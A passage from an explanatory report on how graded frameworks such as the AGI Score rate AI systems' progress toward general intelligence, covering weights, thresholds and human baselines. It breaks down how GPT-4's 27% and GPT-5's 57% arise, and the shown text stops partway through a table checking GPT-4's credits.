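# Measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence: how graded frameworks score AI systems and what moves the scores

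## What a graded capability framework is, and what can move its score

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental tasks people can do, at least as well as people do them. A graded capability framework measures how far a system has progressed toward AGI, rather than whether it qualifies, by rating it on several abilities, such as reasoning, memory and handling images. Researchers can use these ratings to compare different models or successive generations of the same model.

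Asking whether AGI has arrived, yes or no, has not worked well because people who answer mean different things by the question. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an AGI era. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. In the same month, Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

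Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examined nine definitions of AGI in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", and found gaps in each. One common definition is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, but it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which may leave out abilities that have no clear price, such as emotional intelligence. A yes-or-no definition also can't record both how many kinds of task a system can attempt and how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow task, while the early chatbots would attempt almost anything but got much of it wrong. Even Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that AGI had already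 arrived, wanted a "multidimensional scorecard".

Grades take several forms. A percentage measures how much of a fixed list of abilities a system has. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%. A level places a system on a scale of named steps, such as Morris and colleagues' scale from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". A profile reports the result for each ability separately, without a total, as in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026). An index is a score that an organisation publishes for successive models, sometimes changing the tests as they become too easy.

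Level schemes don't end the argument over definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says they make it harder to shift the criteria, because there is no single threshold to change, but adds that no fixed procedure governs how the levels or their tests may change later. People can still disagree about the details of the scoring, so those details need names.

### The parts of a score

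Suppose a language school awards a certificate for four skills: listening, reading, writing and speaking. One question about a recorded conversation is an item. All the listening tests together are the listening battery, though "battery" can also mean all the tests for the certificate. If the school gives no credit for a skill until the candidate reaches 50% in it, then 50% is the threshold. Each skill's share of the final mark is its weight, and the final mark is the aggregate score. A certificate that lists the four marks without adding them is a profile, usually called a cognitive profile when it describes an AI system. Test composition means which tests and items count toward the mark, and in what proportions.

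A candidate can learn little from a mark of 70% without a comparison, so the school might ask a group of native speakers to sit the same papers. Their results are the human baseline. The choice of group matters, because last year's graduates of the course would produce a different baseline.

Test conditions can also affect a score. In a language exam, these include how often a recording is played, whether candidates may keep their notes from one part to the next, and whether they may use a dictionary. For an AI model, software called the harness sets the conditions. It passes the task to the model, controls how much of the earlier work stays available, and connects or withholds tools such as web search.

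### Where the list of abilities comes from

The school can pick its four skills by common sense, but a framework for general intelligence needs a better reason for its list. Hendrycks and colleagues took theirs from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human mental abilities. The theory grew out of the observation that when many people take many different tests, some results rise and fall together. Researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method, to find these clusters of correlated tests, and treat each cluster as a sign of an underlying ability. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, used on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge, and John Horn extended the scheme to about ten abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a re-analysis of more than 400 earlier data sets and arranged abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains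 narrow abilities, such as deduction or associative memory, which is the linking of things that had no previous connection. Broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning or visual processing, each include a group of narrow ones. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

The joint name suggests more agreement than there was. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) traces the merger to a 1986 meeting in Dallas between Carroll, Horn and the test author Richard Woodcock, who negotiated the common label in 1999, largely for convenience, so that teams revising two intelligence tests could refer to the same model. Carroll put a single general ability, *g*, at the top of his hierarchy, but Horn thought *g* was a statistical by-product, not a real ability.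 McGrew, who worked with both men, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. Critics have also complained of circular reasoning, because test developers built one family of tests on the theory and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew considers that objection out of date and cites an analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests.

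The list of broad abilities keeps changing, which affects how AI systems are scored. Psychologists have since split one of them, long-term retrieval, into learning and retrieval. A scheme that weights broad abilities equally gives each 12.5% if there are eight and 10% if there are ten, so the total depends on which version of the theory the scheme uses. The correlations also come from people, and Morris and colleagues warn that psychological tests need checking before anyone uses them on computers, since many may not measure the same things in computers as in humans.

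### From results to a total

Most percentages and indexes come out of a weighted sum:

S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here S is the aggregate score, cᵢ is the credit a system earns on test i, wᵢ is the weight of that test, and the weights add up to 1. The credit may equal the result on the test. If there is a threshold, the credit is zero below it and either the result or a fixed amount above it. A level replaces the sum with a condition, such as matching the median skilled adult on most tasks. A profile lists the separate results without combining them.

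A candidate at the language school scores 80 in listening, 90 in reading, 70 in writing and 40 in speaking. With equal weights and no threshold, the total is 70. With the threshold of 50, speaking earns nothing and the same answers total 60. Without the threshold, but with weights of 20% for listening, 40% for reading, 30% for writing and 10% for speaking, they total 77. Thresholds also make totals jump when a score crosses them. Under equal weights, an improvement in speaking from 49 to 50 raises the total by 12.5 points.

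### What can move the total

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) expresses a test score as a function of the model, the set of test items, the prompting method, the generation settings, the scoring rule, and noise. This section groups the prompting method and generation settings with the harness as testing conditions. Grades that compare a system with people also depend on the human baseline.

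Readers usually assume that a higher score comes from a change of model. Even when it does, the gain may not reflect greater ability, because the newer model's training data may have included the test items or close variants of them. Researchers call this contamination.

The choice of test items can change a score even when none of them is faulty. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports 100 simulations that drew sets of 1,000 items from a large pool in four ways, each giving a different mixture of subjects. Changing the mixture changed the scores and the ranks of particular models, and in some pairs the lower-scoring model became the higher-scoring one.

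A scoring rule can depend on a detail as small as a date. WorkBench, a test of office tasks such as sending email and scheduling meetings, used to fail models that drew a correct chart but let it run to the current day, one day past the last data. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) changes the rule to accept either end date, which affects 56 of the 690 tasks.

Testing conditions vary more than published comparisons suggest. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that OpenAI, in its GPT-4 report, used different numbers of worked examples for different tests and prompted the model to reason step by step for one mathematics test. Burnell and colleagues accept that testing a whole system, including its tools, makes its measured intelligence depend on the harness. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still favour testing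 the whole system because people use the whole system and its parts are increasingly hard to separate.

Changing the human baseline affects only grades defined by comparison with people, but it can change those grades even when the system's answers stay the same. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the people, the tasks and the method of combining results. Frameworks differ in the people they choose. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary schooling, and Morris and colleagues, for most of their levels, use adults who already have the skill in question. A system may well write better than most adults but worse than most adults who write competently.

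### Splitting a change in two

School testing ran into this problem decades ago. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks what American pupils know, has a maxim, quoted in National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017): "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The assessment's reading scores fell steeply between 1984 and 1986, and Zwick (1992) recounts that part of the fall came from changes in the test, including the order of its contents. AI testers can hardly follow this maxim for long, since models reach the top of the scale on old tests and the questions leak, but they can measure how much of a change in scores comes from changing the test.

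Suppose an old model scores 60 on an old test and 30 on a new, harder one, while a new model scores 80 and 55.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 30 |
| New model | 80 | 55 |

Anyone who compares each model's score on the test of its own day sees a fall from 60 to 55. That change splits exactly into a model effect and a test effect:

S(new model, new test) − S(old model, old test) = [S(new model, old test) − S(old model, old test)] + [S(new model, new test) − S(new model, old test)]

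On the old test, the model effect is 80 − 60 = +20. With the new model, the test effect is 55 − 80 = −25. Together they make −5. The model effect can equally be measured on the new test, where it is 55 − 30 = +25. The test effect is then measured with the old model and is 30 − 60 = −30, so the sum is again −5. Both splits are correct. They differ by 5 points because the new model's advantage is larger on the new test, perhaps because that test has more of the items at which the model improved. In both splits the new model is clearly better, even though the headline score fell by 5 points.

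"Test" in this formula covers everything except the model. If the harness or the scoring rule changed along with the items, the test effect combines the effects of all these changes, and separating them requires more runs that change one thing at a time.

*What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (Chen and Li, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to fact-checking programs, which earn a point only when both the answer and the supporting evidence are right. A better source of evidence raised the score by 9.61 points. The answers accounted for 1.69 points of that gain when Chen and Li swapped the scored evidence first, and for 0.53 points when they swapped the answers first. Averaging the two orders in the toy example gives a model effect of +22.5 and a test effect of −27.5, but the average doesn't show how much the result depends on the order. Chen and Li only had to rescore saved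 answers, but when the test items change, someone must run the old model on the new items or the new model on the old ones.

The split is impossible without at least one such run, which gives both models a score on a common test. The figures 60 and 55 alone are equally consistent with a much better model on a much harder test and a slightly worse model on the same test. Where no common test exists, researchers have to use linking, which places results from different tests on one scale using other models or items that the tests share.

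Rerunning an older model can help separate the causes of a rise in scores, as WorkBench shows. Its best published result rose from 43% in 2024, by GPT-4, to 97.7% in 2026, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Styles and Miller also reran GPT-4, which scored 49% on the old version of the test and 57% on the corrected one. The fairer test therefore accounts for 8 points of the rise. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-4 by about 41 points on the corrected version, and this gap is due to the model if the two runs had similar conditions. The remaining 6 points are the difference between GPT-4's published score and its repeat score on the same old tasks, and they appear to come from the run conditions or chance. The gain in skill is probably at most 41 points, because the tasks and their answers have been public since 2024 and Styles and Miller cannot cleanly separate skill from memory.

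## The AGI Score: how ten abilities become one percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025 because they thought the criteria for AGI shifted whenever AI systems mastered something new. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as versatile and proficient as those of a well-educated adult. Versatility is the breadth of those abilities, and proficiency is their depth. The AGI Score combines both into one percentage, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI.

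The 33 authors, including the CHC theorist Kevin McGrew, test abilities separately because a system can often complete a complex task by using a strong ability to compensate for a weak one. Many of the tests look trivial to a person, such as saying which of two notes is higher or finding a path through a maze, but GPT-5 could solve only about half of them.

### Ten abilities, 10% each

Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, here called points, and the authors divide those points among narrower abilities.

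| Code | Ability | How its 10 points divide |
|---|---|---|
| K | General knowledge | Commonsense, science, social science, history and culture: 2 each |
| RW | Reading and writing | Recognising letters and words: 1; reading, writing and English usage: 3 each |
| M | Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus: 2 each |
| R | On-the-spot reasoning | Induction (finding a rule from examples): 4; deduction and theory of mind (working out what others know or believe): 2 each; planning and adaptation: 1 each |
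| WM | Working memory | Visual: 4; textual, auditory and cross-modal: 2 each |
| MS | Long-term memory storage | Associations: 4; gist of stories and events: 3; exact recall: 3 |
| MR | Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency: 6; avoiding hallucinations: 4 |
| V | Visual processing | Perception: 4; generating images and video: 3; visual reasoning: 2; scanning a complex picture: 1 |
| A | Auditory processing | Speech recognition: 4; voice: 3; speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgment: 1 each |
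| S | Speed | Ten simple timed tasks: 1 each |

The list follows CHC theory closely but not exactly. General knowledge merges two of the theory's broad abilities, and speed draws on at least two more. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out the physical and sensory abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six such abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten abilities the same 10% weight for two reasons. First, equal weights reward breadth, which is half of their definition. Second, they wanted to show that they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. A psychologist might want to give extra weight to on-the-spot reasoning, because tests of it predict people's results on other mental tests well, but the researchers doubt that this correlation carries over to AI systems.

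Equal weighting is a reasonable choice when the right weights are unknown, but it doesn't come from CHC theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* separates the theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests for machines and weight them. Factor analysis can show that hearing and reasoning are distinct abilities in people, but not that they should count equally toward an AGI score.

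Within each ability, the weights are often unequal. Speech recognition is worth 4 points, as many as deduction, planning and adaptation combined. The authors explain a few of these choices. For instance, they give visual working memory twice the weight of textual or auditory working memory because other parts of the framework already test those two to some extent.

### From test results to points

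Most points depend on passing a threshold. To earn the 2 points in commonsense, a system must exceed 85% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and 80% on a set of questions about ordinary moral judgments, with no partial credit.

To get the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of very specific factual questions, without using a search engine. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an essay co-written by Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the framework, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%. Cutting this rate from 30% to 6% would make a model far more reliable but add no points to its AGI Score, while a further cut from 5.1% to 4.9% would add all 4.

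Several thresholds can apply at once. The 2 points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five tests, which cover skills such as mental rotation, reading charts and telling the time from a clock face. A system with 95% on four of them and 79% on the fifth gets no points. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of one of these tests, SPACE, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%. The improvement adds no points, because both results are below 80%.

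The thresholds also represent different levels of human performance. Some are measured human results, such as 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a test of logical deduction, or a word error rate of 5.83% when transcribing clear speech. Many others are round numbers, and at least three of these are lower than what people achieve:

| Test | What it covers | Threshold | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialViz-Bench | Mental rotation and folding | 80% | About 82% |
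| SPACE | Spatial reasoning | 80% | 88.9% (on part of the test) |
| MindCube | Picturing a space from a few views | 90% (on a small version) | About 95% (on a subset) |

The human figure for SPACE comes from Khoja and Hiscott, and the other two come from the research group Epoch AI, in its entries on *SpatialViz-Bench* and MindCube. A system can pass these tests while doing slightly worse than the people who took them. The knowledge tests are more demanding because they require the top mark of 5 on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary pupils take after university-level courses. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a 5 often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who sit the exam. So "human level" means a little below average on the spatial tests and well above average on the knowledge tests.

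The AGI Score caps the credit for school subjects. Science covers physics, chemistry and biology. A top mark in one subject earns 1 point and top marks in two earn the maximum of 2, so a system that knows chemistry and biology but no physics still gets full credit. The same rule applies to the five social sciences and the four branches of history. The aim is to check for appreciable knowledge of a field, since few educated adults know every subject in it.

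Visual perception is scored on five tasks, which include recognising objects and noticing what is wrong with a picture or a video. A system gets 2 points if it is proficient at one task, and its score stays at 2 until it is proficient at all five, when it rises to 4.

Induction uses percentile bands. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which each puzzle is a grid of patterns with one missing, and the candidate works out the rule and picks the pattern that completes the grid. The authors keep two private sets of puzzles, each in a visual version and a version described in words. They average the system's percentile over the two sets, compared with a human population, and convert it as follows:

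| Percentile | Points, for each version |
|---|---|
| Below the 50th | 0 |
| 50th to just below the 90th | 1 |
| 90th or above | 2 |

The two versions are worth up to 4 points in total, and GPT-5 earned 2. Khoja and Hiscott write that leading models did worse than most people on the visual puzzles but better than most when given the same puzzles in words, with a gap of 15 to 40 points. GPT-5 probably earned both of its points on the verbal version. If so, its missing points may reflect poor visual perception more than poor reasoning, although the framework counts them under reasoning.

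### Necessary tests, sufficient tests and human judgment

Hendrycks and colleagues call some test results "necessary" and others "sufficient", and the difference affects how much the grader has to decide. Planning has two necessary conditions: 90% on Natural Plan, which includes tasks such as fitting flights and a meeting into a 14-day trip, and 90% on a set of block-stacking problems. A system that fails either one gets no point, and the grader may still find that a system that passes both can't plan.

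Meeting a sufficient condition earns the point, but a system that doesn't meet it could in principle earn the point with other evidence. For example, making fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is sufficient for the point in adaptation. In this test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

Most of the sufficient conditions are subject to checks for memorisation and robustness. To guard against contamination, the authors tell graders to rephrase the questions or use similar ones and check whether performance drops. They don't say how large a drop would cancel the credit. They say they usually treat passing a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, although their appendices often use "sufficient", especially for mathematics and school subjects.

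Many points have no numerical test. To assess image generation, a grader might ask for an image of Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington does chin-ups, with Lincoln barefoot and Washington in boots, and then look at the result. For long videos, the grader shows the system a film and asks about its plot. In one example, the grader asks for a number that nobody mentions in *Star Wars*, and the correct response is that the film doesn't give it. The 3 points for voice depend on whether the speech sounds natural and whether the conversation flows without long delays.

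Testing long-term memory storage also relies mostly on example tasks. The grader gives the system a limerick or a 3,000-word story, then the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, and then asks it to recite the limerick or explain the plot. The questions must come in a new session with external tools switched off. Otherwise the model could keep the whole text in its context window, the material it can process at once, and appear to remember it. "A Definition of AGI" calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that a long context window can't replace memory in work that lasts days or weeks.

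### Mathematics from item to total

Answers to individual questions contribute to the score. In mathematics, for example, one arithmetic question reads roughly as follows. Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones. She buys 6 bags of blue pens, with 9 in each, and 2 bags of red pens, with 6 in each. How many pens does she have? The answer is 98.

The item comes from GSM8K, a collection of simple word problems. A system that answers more than 95% of them correctly and passes the checks for memorisation receives both points for arithmetic. The other areas are scored similarly, with one point for rudimentary ability and a second for proficiency. The easier algebra, geometry and probability questions are at the level of the SAT, the American university entrance test.

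| Area | First point | Second point | Sufficient for both | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Sums with numbers of up to five digits | Simple word problems | Over 95% on GSM8K | 2 | 2 |
| Algebra | SAT level | School competition level | Over 90% on the algebra part of MATH | 1 | 2 |
| Geometry | SAT level | School competition level | Over 95% on the geometry part of MATH | 0 | 2 |
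| Probability | SAT level | Undergraduate level | No test named | 1 | 2 |
| Calculus | First AP course | Second AP course and calculus with several variables | No test named | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | | **4** | **10** |

MATH is a public set of competition problems. For probability and calculus, the authors provide only sample questions, such as finding the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight when it has accepted 12 reservations for 10 seats. The grader has to decide how many questions to ask and how many correct answers make a system proficient.

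GPT-4 earned 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4 points, or 40% of the credit for mathematics. Mathematics has a weight of 10%, so this added 4 percentage points to its AGI Score. The scoring discards much of the detail, because thousands of answers become a few percentages, those percentages become 0, 1 or 2 points per area, and only the sum of those points counts toward the AGI Score.

The scale also stops at human level, because the definition of AGI requires the abilities of an educated adult, not superhuman ones. GPT-5 already has all 10 points in mathematics, so no later model can score higher there. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have the full 2 points in textual working memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain that GPT-5's better handling of long texts appears in its reading score instead.

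### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Model | K | RW | M | R | WM | MS | MR | V | A | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3% | **27%** |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 9% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% | 3% | **57%** |

"A Definition of AGI" describes these profiles as "jagged". GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the abilities that benefit most from large amounts of training text, but only 28 of the 70 points for the other seven abilities. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any points for long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott attribute GPT-5's higher score mainly to image and audio support, a larger context window and better mathematics.

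Speed is a less obvious weakness. Both models read, write and do simple sums faster than people, which earned each model 3 points. They got nothing for the other seven timed tasks, which include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. Time spent reasoning counts towards a model's response time, and GPT-5 sometimes reasoned at length about questions that needed almost no thought.

The totals depend on weighting all ten abilities equally. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to about 51%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 24%. If mathematics counted for 20% instead, GPT-5 would rise to about 62% and GPT-4 to about 28%. GPT-5 stays far ahead in both cases, so the ranking of the two models is much more reliable than the claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI.

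### What the authors claim and what they disclaim

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their framework as a set of tasks rather than a dataset or an automatic evaluation. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. They argue that this makes the definition more robust than a fixed benchmark, since a model can pass a particular set of questions without having the ability they test. When a test leaks or becomes too easy, graders can replace it and keep the task.

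The drawback is that the score isn't tied to a fixed set of tests. The paper acknowledges that different people could issue different scores, and leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. It scores GPT-5 at 57%, but *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, from the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, gives 58%. That difference is trivial and may simply come from an earlier draft. But a future grader using newer tests could differ by much more, and would have to score GPT-5 again on those tests to find how much of a new model's change in score came from the model.

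"A Definition of AGI" also acknowledges that its weights are one of many possible configurations and that others could be reasonable. Its examples are in English and lean towards American culture. The paper separates human-level AI from economically valuable AI, so the score doesn't directly predict how much work a system could automate. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit, but the paper points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

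*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition also leaves unclear whether a system must show initiative or only perform well when prompted. Nearly all the tests start with a prompt, so a system could reach 100% without ever choosing a task for itself.

It is also unclear how many people would reach 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say the figure represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, which is more than having a college degree. By definition, only one person in ten in the comparison population reaches the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, and hardly anyone without tools can produce a realistic video of a bear catching a fish. The researchers acknowledge that making images and videos is a different kind of task for a machine, but they include it because they consider turning abstract ideas into pictures a critical part of general intelligence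 today. They publish no total score for a human, and the 100% standard combines many separate tests and groups of people, so nobody knows where a typical well-educated adult would fall on the scale.

The most serious reservation in *A Definition of AGI* is that the total can hide a severe weakness. A system could have an AGI Score of 90%, which sounds nearly complete, and still score zero for long-term memory storage. It would be unable to retain what it learned from one session to the next, so its users would have to explain everything again each time. The paper therefore recommends publishing the cognitive profile beside the score.

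The paper compares a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, but the AGI Score is a plain sum, so 10 points for mathematics fully make up for 10 missing points in memory. If the engine comparison is right, the sum overstates how capable an uneven system is. The sum is easier to defend if strong abilities can compensate for weak ones, the way long context windows partly compensate for weak memory.

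### Later models and the forecast for 95%

Hendrycks and colleagues appear to have published no official score for any model after GPT-5. Their project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relies on the scores in the original paper. The Center for AI Safety does test newer models. Its AI Dashboard, introduced in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, ranks them by average results on sets of text, vision and risk benchmarks. These averages use different tests and rules, so they can't extend the series of 27% and 57%.

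In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott reached this view by considering what kind of progress each ability's missing points would require. They expected ordinary research and engineering to close nearly all the gaps, including those in visual reasoning, hallucinations and audio. They thought long-term memory storage would take a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024, but not a new paradigm.

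The forecast depends most on memory. A system with no memory storage can't score more than 90%. The score moves in whole points, so a system above 95% can miss at most 4 and needs at least 6 of the 10 points for memory, even with full marks everywhere else. The forecast is Khoja's own, but the paper's authors together said only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In a note on a later cross-post of his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast, but he gave no AGI Score for them.

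## The rise from 27% to 57% taken apart

The graders scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same tasks, with the same thresholds and weights, so none of the 30-point rise comes from a change in the test. The size of the rise still depends on what the graders counted as GPT-4, where the thresholds are set, and the choice to weight all ten abilities equally.

Hendrycks and colleagues publish the credit for each part of each ability, which shows where the points came from.

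| Ability | Gain | Parts that gained |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | +7 | Deduction +2, induction +2, theory of mind +2, planning +1 |
| Mathematics | +6 | Geometry +2, calculus +2, algebra +1, probability +1 |
| Auditory processing | +6 | Speech recognition +4, voice +2 |
| Reading and writing | +4 | English usage +2, letters and words +1, reading +1 |
| Visual processing | +4 | Perception +2, generating images and video +2 |
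| Working memory | +2 | Visual +1, cross-modal +1 |
| General knowledge | +1 | Culture +1 |
| Memory storage, memory retrieval, speed | 0 | None |

Reasoning and mathematics together account for 13 of the 30 points gained. GPT-4 scored zero on all five parts of reasoning. GPT-5 scores full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and zero for adaptation.

The reading and writing score rose to the full 10 points because GPT-5 fixed three problems with GPT-4. GPT-4 had trouble with questions about single letters, such as how many times "r" occurs in "raspberry", because language models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. Its context window was also too small for long documents, and it was poor at proofreading.

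The single point for knowledge is in culture, which covers current affairs and popular culture. Graders allow a search tool for current affairs, and the questions on popular culture use pictures and music as well as text. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which part GPT-5 passed. The point may come more from a search tool, or from the ability to process images and sound, than from wider knowledge.

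### Twelve points for images and sound

Gains in visual processing, auditory processing and working memory account for 12 points of the 30-point rise, all from tasks that involve images or sound. The GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded worked only with text, so it could only score zero on these tasks. Without those 12 points, GPT-5 would score 45% and the rise would be 18 points. Image input may have helped elsewhere too, since two of the four sample geometry questions include a figure.

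This is a real gain for users, who can now photograph a maths problem or talk to the system. But adding image input is a different kind of progress from solving harder logic problems, and the total score doesn't show how much of the rise came from each.

GPT-4's zero on these parts is less clearly deserved. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it "had no ability to perceive or generate images". However, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published when the model came out, describes it as accepting both images and text, and includes an example in which it explains a joke in a photograph. The report also shows that image input raised GPT-4's result on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for postgraduate applicants, from about the 62nd percentile to the 80th, but slightly lowered its result on one school mathematics competition.

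ETCentric's *ChatGPT Goes Multimodal* (2023) reports that OpenAI previewed GPT-4's vision in March 2023 but was only starting to roll out image input and output to ChatGPT users in October. In its late-September announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), OpenAI also promised paying users spoken conversations. In these, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read it aloud.

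The credit for GPT-4 depends on what counts as the system. The language model alone couldn't hear, because it received only Whisper's text, but it could see and arguably deserved some credit for vision. The whole product, ChatGPT, could see, hear and speak in late 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, a ChatGPT setting, which suggests that they tested the product, but they don't say whether GPT-5 itself or companion models handled the images and speech. A fair comparison would define the system the same way for both generations.

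The table below gives a rough idea of how much this matters by applying the framework's rules to the ChatGPT of late 2023. The figures are estimates, not published scores, and the table has low and high columns because there is little evidence for some parts.

| Part | GPT-5's credit | ChatGPT in late 2023, low | High | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | 2 | 2 | 2 | Proficiency at one task is enough, and GPT-4 could describe pictures |
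| Generating images and video | 2 | 0 | 1 | Image output was only starting to reach users, and video has its own point |
| Speech recognition | 4 | 2 | 4 | Whisper probably met the threshold for clear speech, but OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates |
| Voice | 2 | 0 | 2 | OpenAI called the voices "human-like", but a grader has to judge |
| Visual and cross-modal working memory | 2 | 0 | 2 | Some of the tasks need only still images and words |
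| **Total** | **12** | **4** | **11** | |

On these estimates, the 2023 product would have scored between 31% and 38% instead of 27%, and the rise to GPT-5 would be 19 to 26 points instead of the published 30. The other 4 to 11 points would come from comparing a text-only model with a full product.

Company policy can also affect the score. One sample popular-culture question shows a picture of a person and asks who it is. OpenAI limited ChatGPT's ability to make direct statements about people in images, partly because ChatGPT wasn't always accurate. A system that could recognise the face but declined to name the person would fail the question.

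### How thresholds hide and exaggerate change

A threshold can result in no credit for a large improvement and extra credit for a small one, as with the hallucination rate. Spatial navigation, which is part of visual working memory, is another area where a large improvement earns no credit. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-4o scored 38.8% on the MindCube test and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, but neither model earns credit because the threshold on the framework's small version of the test is 90%. If credit rose in proportion to the score and reached the full amount at 90%, GPT-4o would get about 43% of the credit for this test and GPT-5 about 66%.

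The maximum score for each part also hides change. GPT-4 already had full marks in parts worth 15 points, so its successors could gain nothing there: commonsense, science, social science, history, writing, arithmetic and textual working memory. Writing is the clearest case, because a model earns all 3 points by scoring at least 4 out of 6 on the GRE's writing section. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored exactly 4. By that standard, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would all get the same credit for writing, although GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams.

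In other parts, thresholds make progress look more sudden than it was. Seven parts, worth 14 points, went from zero for GPT-4 in 2023 to full marks for GPT-5 in 2025: letters and words, geometry, calculus, deduction, theory of mind, planning and speech recognition. A model could have some of an ability and still score zero. For theory of mind, it needs at least 87.5% on one test and 85.4% on another, both human-level results, and gets nothing if it falls just short on either.

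GPT-4's 0% for reasoning is easy to misread, because it means only that the model was below the required level on every part. It's hard to believe that GPT-4 had no reasoning ability at all, since in the same year it scored at about the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, which relies heavily on reasoning about written arguments. This doesn't prove that the zero is wrong, because the LSAT isn't one of the framework's tests and memory of similar questions may have helped GPT-4.

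Hendrycks and colleagues publish the credits but not the full set of test results behind them. Without GPT-4's percentages on each test, nobody can tell whether the whole rise would be larger or smaller than 30 points under a smoother rule.

### Checking GPT-4's credits against its results

Some of GPT-4's credits can be compared with results that OpenAI published in 2023, and three of them match. GPT-4 scored 4 on the GRE's writing section, which is just enough for its 3 points in writing. It scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, which is above the 85% that indicates proficiency in reading single sentences. Its top marks in AP psychology, microeconomics and macroeconomics are more than enough for its 2 points in social science.

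Five other credits are harder to reconcile.

| Part | GPT-4's published result | Credit this suggests | Credit given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | AP marks of 5 in biology, 4 in chemistry, 4 in Physics 2 | 1 | 2 |
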